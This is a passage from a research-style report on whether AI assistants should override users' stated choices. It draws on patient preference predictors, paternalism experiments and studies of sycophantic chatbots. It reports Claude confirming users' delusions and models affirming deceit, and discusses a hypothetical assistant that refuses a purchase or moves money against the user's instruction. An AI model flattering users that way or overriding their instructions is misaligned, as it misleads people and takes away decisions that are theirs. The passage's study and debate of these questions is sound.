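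Percentages like these can also flatter surrogates. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gave stroke scenarios to 200 pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a measure called *kappa*:

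$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the share of pairs that agree, and $C$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often patients and surrogates each say yes. With $A$ at 0.96 and $C$ at about 0.951, kappa is 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

One likely reason for the errors is that people assume others are like them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made end-of-life decisions for themselves and predicted their partner's. They mostly predicted that their partner would decide much as they had. Couples may really be alike, but a recent study of surrogates for people with dementia, described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions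 About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), also found that surrogates' own values seem to affect what they recommend. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

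According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. This limits any predictor, human or artificial, because even a perfect record of what these patients wanted last year may be out of date.

### Predicting from what similar people want

Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates with a simple rule drawn from opinion surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. Although the rule takes no account of who the patient is, it was right 78.5% of the time in the scenarios where they could compare the two, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. They suspect that surrogates did better here than in the full review because many of these scenarios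 were easier.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a full proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys to record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which wishes. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter the patient's details and get the probability that they would want a given treatment. The doctor might learn that 90% of similar people wouldn't want antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. The prediction will be wrong for anyone whose wishes are unusual for people like them.

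### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a patient preference predictor that uses the individual patient's own data. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model based on population data might predict that most young women like her would want it to stop, but her emails and earlier medical decisions might suggest that she would want it to continue.

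Their *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, would start from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers would then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on a smaller body of text by or about S. They could use her emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires, or have her choose between options in a game while she was well. Relatives could add what they know. Developers could also train the model for longer on the medical material, so that her shopping history counted for less. The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be.

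### What researchers have built and tested

The first machine-learning predictor appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The researchers built one model from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in health records, and one from richer information about personal preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6%. This is the strongest evidence so far that software can predict a person's wishes better than a relative can. But 70.6% is close to the 68% that surrogates reached in the main review, and the test covered only one treatment.

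Language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and Gonzalez showed GPT-4 a sample of choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in two experiments. In another, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may do better. But in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe such results as predictions of average choices, from data in which people's preferences were much the same. They leave open how well a model can predict differences between patients, which was the reason for personalizing a predictor.

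The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and the system, comes from an early prototype of the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. The prototype asks people about a series of scenarios, learns how they weigh things such as longevity, comfort and being a burden on others, and suggests treatments that fit. The university doesn't say how many people took part, or whether they gave their own answers before they saw the suggestions. If they saw the suggestions first, some of the agreement may be deference to the system.

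According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital used a predictor in routine care as of October 2025, 18 years after one was first proposed. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4.

No test can show conclusively whether a prediction of a patient's wishes was right. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask them, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. The best substitute researchers have is to ask people about imagined scenarios, and perhaps also to interview people who are close to losing the ability to decide.

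### Whether the patient's own reasons matter

Some critics say that even if a predictor became more accurate than relatives, it would still fail to respect the patient, because it wouldn't use the patient's reasons. The philosopher Stephen John gives the example of Jane, an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. Her age and her religion may both help to predict what she would want, so a predictor would use both. But Jane might accept her religion, and not her age, as a reason to refuse a treatment.

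Defenders answer that a predictor treats Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason to want it. They also argue that the treatment is something that happens to Jane, while the surrogate's method of choosing it isn't part of her life. In one of their examples, a patient didn't want anyone to consider her place of birth when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching her wishes about treatment if it uses that fact and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They conclude that using it serves her autonomy better, although it goes against her wish about method, which also deserves some weight.

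The answer works for Jane, who left no instructions, but the patient in the second example did leave one about how others should decide for her. A surrogate who enters her birthplace anyway is overriding that instruction because of a prediction, and her being unconscious doesn't change that. The override may be justified if the treatment matters enough, but the prediction's accuracy can't make her instruction irrelevant.

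The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using the predictor to deciding a court case. If a blue bus kills someone, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town, many legal scholars think this fact alone shouldn't make the company liable, because a court needs evidence about the particular accident. Defenders reply that a court starts by presuming the company isn't liable, whereas doctors would use a predictor mainly when there is no default treatment. They add that some patients have no relatives or friends and have left no record of their wishes, so group statistics may be the only evidence available.

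Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to rely on the patient's own words, partly to meet these objections. Starke and Jox (2024) argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that this wasn't enough, because whether a decision respects someone's autonomy depends on how it is made and what kind of agent makes it, as well as on its accuracy. They thought a language model couldn't understand a patient's reasoning the way someone who has shared the patient's life can. Earp and colleagues replied that nobody demands this of relatives. When a son correctly reports that his father would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't ask whether he fully understands his father's reasons.

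They added in 2026 that a P4 could point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that himself. His family could then judge how much the email shows. This is a good answer, but it suggests that much of the value lies in finding the email. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also from 2026, proposes using AI to retrieve patients' own statements instead of predicting their wishes. The family can then read anything relevant the patient said. If there is nothing relevant, a model has to guess from other material, and the family may not notice, because language models can sound just as confident when they are guessing.

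### Choosing to be predicted

The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many people also have strong preferences about how others work out what they want. A patient might be happy for their daughter to guess their wishes but horrified if a computer went through their social media posts to predict them.

In a 2016 survey, the largest on the subject, Wendler and colleagues asked patients whether and how computer predictions of their wishes should be used. Of those who answered, 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even over the family's objections. Another 15% wanted no predictor at all. No single policy would therefore suit everyone. Respondents also answered on the assumption that a predictor would make surrogates more accurate, which was still unproven.

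The simplest solution is to ask people in advance, as doctors do with advance directives. Someone who has agreed to a P4 and chosen which records it may read has made a decision about their own care, unlike someone whose consent is only imagined. But most people never complete an advance directive, and many of them will probably never answer questions about predictors either. For these patients, Earp and colleagues list options including asking a relative for permission, using only public information, going ahead without consent, and not using a P4, but they don't choose between them.

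Their 2026 paper also discusses a suggestion that seems better than any of these for people who can still decide. A P4 could draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. This would save them work, and the directive would still be their own. Mistakes in the draft would even help, since people may find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to fill in a blank form.

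### The family's part in the decision

Doctors also turn to families for reasons other than accuracy. Some ethicists think families have a right to decide for a relative, whatever the relative would have wanted. That seems too strong. If a 30-year-old is unconscious after a car crash but would recover fully with brief treatment, doctors wouldn't let the family refuse it just because the family preferred to. A weaker claim is that many patients want their family involved. But they often want this because they believe their family knows their wishes, and only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first when told that their family may not know them.

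*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for patients who couldn't make their own. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would want. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient. But a major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, and some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care or that predictors might be biased against minorities.

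A prediction can comfort a relative who would otherwise feel solely responsible for a death, but it can also become hard to refuse. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate P4 could leave relatives and clinicians obliged to follow it. A wife who believes her husband would have wanted to go on living may find it very hard to say so after seeing a predicted 90% probability that he would not have.

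### Why not overrule a patient who can speak?

In *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* (2023), Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno set out how AI predictors might move from theory into hospitals. PhilArchive lists five commentaries published with it in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Ricardo Diaz Milian and Anirban Bhattacharyya warned of "artificial intelligence paternalism" and asked for safeguards before anyone used such systems on patients. Edwin Jesudason objected that people waver about what makes life worth living, so nobody could verify most of the predictors' answers. Seppe Segers noted that the case for predictors might extend to patients who can speak. If doctors should prefer an algorithm to relatives because relatives are biased, these patients are biased too, and an algorithm might one day predict what they want better than they can. Segers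 raised this as a question and did not recommend that doctors overrule them.

Most jurisdictions require a patient's consent to any medical intervention, as Derick Wade noted in his commentary. In the United States, the Quinlan and Cruzan cases helped to establish that people can refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone is unable to decide. A surgeon couldn't insert a feeding tube against Bob's competent refusal, even if certain that he would later be grateful for it.

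The reasons are ethical as well as legal. Substituted judgment exists because the patient can't make a decision, so when the patient has already made one, no prediction is needed. Even a directive written years ago takes priority over what a surrogate thinks the patient would say.

An accuracy score of 70%, or even 99%, can't show that an algorithm knows a person's wishes better than the person does. Every accuracy figure for surrogates and predictors comes from comparing their guesses with what competent people say they want, so any disagreement counts as the predictor's error. A test could instead compare predictions with what patients say after more information and time to think, but doctors who can give a patient both can simply do so and ask again.

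Some of these reasons apply to Ana's assistant and some don't. The law is strict largely because a surgeon who operates without consent cuts into someone's body. Refusing to buy concert tickets is more like declining to prescribe a drug, which doctors may do when they think the drug won't work. The comparison with surgery is closer if Ana tells her assistant to leave her money alone and it moves 900 dollars into a savings account anyway, because it is then acting on something that belongs to her after she has refused. Medicine's stricter rule about refusals suggests that assistants should be more reluctant to do what users have forbidden than to decline what they have ordered.

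The reasons about who decides and how anyone could know better apply fully to Ana's case because, like a competent patient, she has already said what she wants.

Doctors also have safeguards that assistants lack. A doctor who doubts that a patient can decide has to assess the patient, usually face to face, and other doctors or a court can review the conclusion. An assistant may have only a short message sent at midnight, and it can't easily tell whether Ana is drunk.

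Even if saving a life doesn't justify overruling a competent patient, saving a user 900 dollars might still justify interfering with a purchase, because people's claim to control their bodies is much stronger than their claim to a smoothly completed purchase. But a doctor who expects a patient to regret refusing treatment can still say so, explain the risks again and come back the next day. A competent patient could also look at a predictor's answer herself and, if it differs from hers, work out whether she has overlooked something or the prediction is wrong.

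## Experiments: how people respond when a system or adviser decides for them

Groll's hypothetical patient Bob resents a doctor who treats his refusal as one consideration among many, but real people might mind less or not notice. Psychologists and economists have tested how people react to advisers who tell them what to pick and to software that serves their aspirations instead of their impulses.

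### Clicks and ideals

What people want to read often differs from what they wish they wanted to read. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender for each of these preferences. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They also rated how likely they would be to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models on the "now" and "later" ratings for 42 of the articles to predict how much a person would actually and ideally want to read the other ten.

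In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave only the "now" and "later" ratings for the 42 articles. Each then received one of the remaining ten articles, which was either the one the models predicted they would actually most want, the one they would ideally most want, or a random one. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. For many people the actual and ideal picks were the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. In this group, the ideal picks were more often personal finance tips, and the actual picks were more often a story about a paternity scandal.

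| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
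| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This is good evidence that software can act on people's predicted ideals and leave them feeling better off. The models in the main experiment predicted the ideals of people who hadn't stated them, using answers from others who had. But participants hadn't asked for the other article, so there was no expressed choice to override. An assistant that did the same for Ana would be choosing which concerts to mention to her, which is very different from refusing to buy a ticket she has ordered.

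Part of the design comes closer to an override. Before reading, people could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. The researchers then gave everybody the recommended article, including the 60% of the ideal group who had turned it down. Ideal targeting benefited the people who had turned their article down about as much as those who had accepted it. So someone can refuse an improving article, get it anyway and feel that it did them good. But the researchers compared these people with others who had refused a tempting article and also got it anyway. Nobody who refused got a random article instead, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been happier with one. Reading the unwanted article also took only a couple of minutes.

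The predictions were fairly rough. The models' top pick was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Personalization also added little to the ideal picks, which scored 68 out of 100. Recommending everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65. For actual preferences the gain was larger, from 52 to 59. One possible reason is that people's ideals are more alike than their actual preferences, at least for news. If that is true more widely, a system that serves ideals has less reason to treat its users differently, and the worry that such systems will make everyone alike has some basis.

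A quick rating of what one would "ideally" read also falls short of informed, calm reflection, and may partly record what people think a sensible person reads. Engagement measures have well-known faults, but *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that replacing them with stated preferences is no solution, because people often can't explain their preferences. For example, they know that the nachos look better without knowing why. The paper recommends adding stated preferences to what recommenders predict.

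Khambatta's participants were also willing to pay more for the ideal version, but payment is a poor measure of how much a recommender helps. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) had people choose from ranked lists of lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by their value to that person, and another also factored in their cost to the platform. After ten rounds with each, people could pay to raise their chance of getting the better algorithm for the last ten. They paid a positive amount on average, but it barely depended on how much they stood to gain from the better algorithm.

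### Advisers who say what they would do

*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 people in total. In the first, 196 people in Chicago parks imagined being patients who had to choose between two procedures with different risks and had asked the doctor what to do. Half read that the doctor recommended one procedure, and the other half read that the doctor said the choice was theirs. People rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04 out of 7) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68), and were more willing to go back to that doctor. They rated the two doctors as equally ethical.

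Later experiments found a similar preference with financial advisers and among people who hadn't asked for a recommendation. The preference shrank but didn't disappear when the adviser who left the choice open also explained what other people in the same position had chosen. When people read about both doctors side by side, 67.5% preferred the one who made a recommendation, but about half of 127 physicians thought patients would prefer the one who left the choice to them.

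Kassirer and her colleagues call an adviser who recommends an option paternalistic. In this report's terms, that adviser is only advising, because the patient can still choose the other procedure. The researchers say they aren't suggesting that people want "hard" or coercive paternalism. Their results support an assistant that tells Ana, "I wouldn't buy these." They also suggest that such advice is influential. In one experiment, about 92% of the people who received a recommendation followed it, although neither option was objectively better.

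The last experiment is the most relevant to Ana because it used real stakes. Its 805 participants chose between two raffles with small cash prizes and small losses, after hearing from a fictitious raffle expert. Overall, participants neither liked nor paid the expert more for recommending a raffle than for telling them to pick whichever they were comfortable with. Only people who had found the choice difficult preferred a recommendation, and some who had found it easy leaned the other way. Ana has already made up her mind at midnight, so she is more like the participants who found the choice easy.

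Participants didn't change their ratings after learning whether they had won or lost the raffle. That is reasonable, since a raffle depends on luck, but the result still gives a company some reason to doubt that good outcomes will win over users it has overruled.

### Assistants that act without asking

People seem to want AI assistants to help without acting alone. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of AI assistants with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. The study contrasts the two as levels of initiative, so "soft" seems to mean that the assistant intervenes gently, not that it first checks whether a choice was voluntary. In a companion study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), participants most often chose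 to hand over part of a task rather than all or none of it.

The 305 participants resisted autonomous action even when they didn't think it reduced their autonomy. They may have been worried about mistakes, or they may have wanted to be asked first even if they would have agreed. If they wanted to be asked, a company can't discover the objection by asking users whether they feel less free.

Users may also not object because they don't know anything has happened. Psychologists call the urge to resist a loss of freedom *reactance*. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online e-commerce experiment with 137 people, motivated by the worry that AI is too opaque for reactance to protect anyone. Ana may well be furious if her assistant tells her that it won't buy the concert tickets, but she won't complain if it hides the concert from her, so hiding will look like the gentler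 policy in the company's records.

Letting people correct a system makes them more willing to use it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose between recommendations from a person and from an algorithm, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and that share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust its recommendations. But the adjustments reduced accuracy. A company that cared only about accuracy would remove the option to adjust, and would lose some users. Accuracy only applies where there is a right answer, such as the date of Ana's rent payment. It is much less clear that there is a right answer about whether she should go to the concert.

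### Getting something other than what one chose

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner that didn't always match their choice. People who got the partner they had chosen reported more enjoyment and more empathy, though the effect on empathy was small (a standardized coefficient of 0.20).

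People who talked to an AI gave better ratings on all four outcomes if they had chosen an AI than if they had asked for something else. For people who talked to a human, it made no detectable difference whether they had chosen one. The AI got better ratings than the human only among people who had wanted an AI. This suggests that an assistant can't assume people will value an outcome as much when it imposes that outcome as when they choose it.

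The researchers overrode participants' choices by random assignment and didn't claim to know better. An assistant that did might provoke more anger, or less if it explained itself well. According to the paper's full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. This shift, seen here in real people, is the difficulty with later approval that Carroll and colleagues described.

### Chatbots that agree

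An assistant can also fail people by agreeing with them too readily. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees", describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default settings.

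People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one. The learning was self-reported, and the experiment didn't test whether anybody made a better decision about the relationship. As Lee notes, it also covered only one conversation on one kind of topic.

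People still prefer agreement after trying the alternatives. In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

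This preference may be harmful. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

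Giving Ana the challenging chatbot after she has picked the agreeable one overrides her choice, and there is little evidence that she would endorse it. Someone who favours acting on predicted endorsement could argue for overruling users like her because they are worse off for choosing flattery and would probably want an honest adviser on reflection. But Hall and Hart's participants got more from being challenged and also liked it less, and the experiment didn't test which of those they would care about more on reflection. The case for changing the default is stronger, because the people who got the ordinary chatbot hadn't asked it to agree with them. Its makers had built it that way, so they can make it less flattering without going against anything a user has said. There is also reason to offer the choice, since 45% of the 500 people picked one of the other two chatbots.

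### People in charge of someone else's choice

An assistant's designers decide when it may step in, and *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) studied how people use that kind of power. In two experiments, a participant called the choice architect was matched with a stranger, the chooser, who faced a choice between a guaranteed 15 euros and a lottery worth 16 euros on average. The architect could let the chooser decide or impose one of the options. Architects always knew the lottery's odds, but choosers sometimes didn't.

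Architects intervened more than 60% less often when the chooser had full information, so most of them behaved somewhat like soft paternalists. In the second experiment, architects could also inform the chooser, and about 80% did. Those who imposed an option were about 30 percentage points less likely to share the information.

Grossmann then told some architects which option the chooser would have picked with full information, which is close to a perfect forecast, at least of how information would change the choice. Architects used it, but their own preferences influenced them about as much. They also leaned towards the safe option. When the architect and the chooser both preferred the safe 15 euros, the architect imposed it in 79.6% of cases, compared with only 52.2% for the lottery when both preferred that. Grossmann suggests that architects were avoiding regret, since nobody can lose by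 taking the 15 euros.

Grossmann's model of the architect makes it possible to see how much this matters. The architect values imposing option $z$ at

$$W(z) = \phi\,U(z) + (1-\phi)\,V(z).$$

Here $U(z)$ is 1 if the architect prefers $z$ and 0 if not, $V(z)$ is the same for the chooser, and $\phi$ is the weight that architects give to their own preference. Grossmann estimates $\phi$ at about one third. Suppose an architect prefers the safe money and thinks the chooser would want the lottery with probability $q$. Imposing the lottery is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}q$ and imposing the safe money is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-q)$, so the architect picks the lottery only if $q$ is above 0.75. An architect who prefers the lottery would impose it if $q$ were above 0.25. If both architects thought $q$ was 0.5, each would impose their own preferred option and could sincerely believe that they had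 taken the chooser's wishes into account.

A designer who thinks 900 dollars is a ridiculous price for a concert is in the same position when deciding how sure the assistant must be before it refuses. The preference for safe options is a separate problem because it affects even designers who like concerts, since users rarely complain about money left in their account. The model also gives no value to having the last say and counts freedom only as a way to get a good result, so it describes people who have in effect set $S$ to zero. Grossmann's participants handled small sums for strangers. People who design a product for paying customers may be more careful, or may have more reason to favour their own side.

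### Accepting an override and permitting one

A company could run a more direct experiment by having an assistant actually refuse a random half of the orders it predicts people will regret, carry out the other half, and ask everybody about it that night and again a month later. The results would show how angry people were, how many stopped using the assistant, and whether people whose orders it refused felt better off than people whose orders it carried out. These results matter because anger and lost trust count against overriding people, and a benefit that nobody ever feels is doubtful.

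But the company would need the participants' permission to run the experiment. If they agreed beforehand that the assistant might refuse some of their orders, the experiment would measure how people react to overrides they had authorized, and most of them would have less to complain about than Ana. If they hadn't agreed, then according to the view the company set out to test, it would be wronging some of them by making decisions that were theirs to make.

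A high rate of acceptance also wouldn't settle whether the refusals were permissible. Kassirer and her colleagues think ethicists should pay attention to what advisees want, but say they aren't making claims about how anyone should practise medicine. Both positions seem right. People's reactions are evidence about what they value and how much they mind, but someone who doesn't mind a refusal hasn't given the assistant the authority to refuse. Even if nine users in ten didn't mind, the tenth would still have lost her say, and the others can't consent for her.

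## Deployed assistants: what usage records and tests of models show

Companies that run AI assistants already have records of millions of conversations, so they can learn something about overriding users without that experiment. In most of the conversations that worry researchers, the assistant agreed with people too readily or made decisions for them at their request, rather than overruling them.

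### What Anthropic counted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from mid-December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or acts against those values. It uses "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, close to what Enoch calls commitments. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft her a public comment that misstates her view.

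A single transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information. | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information. |
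| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong. | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI. |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over single important decisions. | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life. |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

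Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with them. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Other users asked for moral verdicts, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. It also wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them. Users had usually asked for the verdict or the message, so if they would have rejected it on reflection, Claude made a deferential error.

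### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments or distorted actions each got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for later messages in the same conversation that suggested the harm had happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of distorted actions like these got a much lower share of thumbs up than average. But when users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, and most of those users still held the beliefs.

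This is good evidence for defenders of predicted endorsement, because it suggests that people's approval in the moment is a poor guide to what they will endorse later. It also suggests that asking again later doesn't always help, since someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful to have learned of it.

The evidence of regret is weaker than the evidence of approval. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 out of 1.5 million, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These figures are probably too low, because few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice. But the regretted messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel. Someone might have been happy with the same message if their former partner had replied warmly. Like Ana's regret if the band plays badly, this regret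 doesn't show that the choice went against the person's values.

Companies have a reason to care about this because they use people's preferences to train their models, often through a *preference model*, a program that learns to score replies by how much people will like them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick among Claude's answers. Picking the highest-scoring answers didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the preference model didn't favor such replies the way users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them.

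### Who decides what is inauthentic

Critics of overriding people can use the same study, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged which conversations put users' values at risk, using descriptions the researchers wrote. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't graded severe.

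The grades are easiest to trust for beliefs, since a claim about being stalked is true or false whatever the user values. They are harder to trust for value judgments. Teresa isn't acting against her values when she leaves large decisions to her church's elders. If she asked Claude instead, her messages might look much like those of someone who had lost confidence in her own judgment. Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose to defer to others, and that deferring isn't disempowering in itself. But their classifier assesses one conversation at a time, so it usually can't distinguish chosen deference from lost confidence.

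The classifier was meant to flag users who treated Claude as their master, but it also wrongly flagged users who made Claude call them "master". In the test of the preference model, the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one version added something like "but you know best".

The researchers' own criticism would apply to an assistant that overrode users based on such a classifier. They argue that an AI that substitutes its value judgments for the user's, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering that user. They suggest instead that assistants check in with users from time to time, as friends do, and that an assistant could remember what a user values. Remembering would help only if the memory were accurate and the user could correct it.

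### People who ask to be told

Anthropic's researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone's habits over time. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) could follow people's habits because they asked them to upload their own chat histories. They define using a chatbot as an *oracle* as asking it to settle a subjective personal question for you. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle question. Asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair is not, because the user still has to decide whether it was fair.

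An AI model labelled the 140,834 messages that 52 American participants had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of oracle requests rose steadily over the period (its correlation with time was 0.80). People increasingly asked the chatbot to make decisions for them and to interpret their own or other people's behaviour, while requests for a range of options became relatively less common. A much larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 shows a weaker version of the same trend.

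Asking for a decision was the most common use of AI in participants' records, but it came fourth when they ranked their own uses before seeing the results. Only 12 of the 52 ranked their most frequent use first. After seeing their results, 35 expressed surprise, and one wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they planned to use AI less as an oracle.

These participants had seen a summary of their own behaviour and had a chance to think about it, which is roughly what Stray and colleagues recommended for social media. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what people endorse than a thumbs up. But the tool described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather be described the second way. The sample was also small, and everyone in it was willing to upload years of private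 messages.

23 people said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. An assistant that assumed everyone wanted to rely on it less would have been wrong about more than half of them. One participant described handing decisions to AI when under stress and preferring to work things out themselves when life was normal. An assistant could treat the preference from calmer times as the real one, or it could conclude that this person has found a sensible way to get through bad weeks.

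An assistant's behaviour also affects how often people ask it to decide. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a contradicting one or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up about 5.5% of messages to each of the flattering and contradicting chatbots, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. So a company can't treat users' requests for answers as wholly independent evidence of what they want, just as it can't rely on approval that its own intervention produced.

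In another test, 200 people compared ordinary replies, which settled the question for the user, with replies from models trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. They preferred the ordinary replies, but when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation", they chose the others. These answers don't show which replies they would choose on reflection, since people often don't want to develop their own interpretation of a text message. The same limit applies to Hall and Hart's study, whose participants liked one chatbot and learned more from another.

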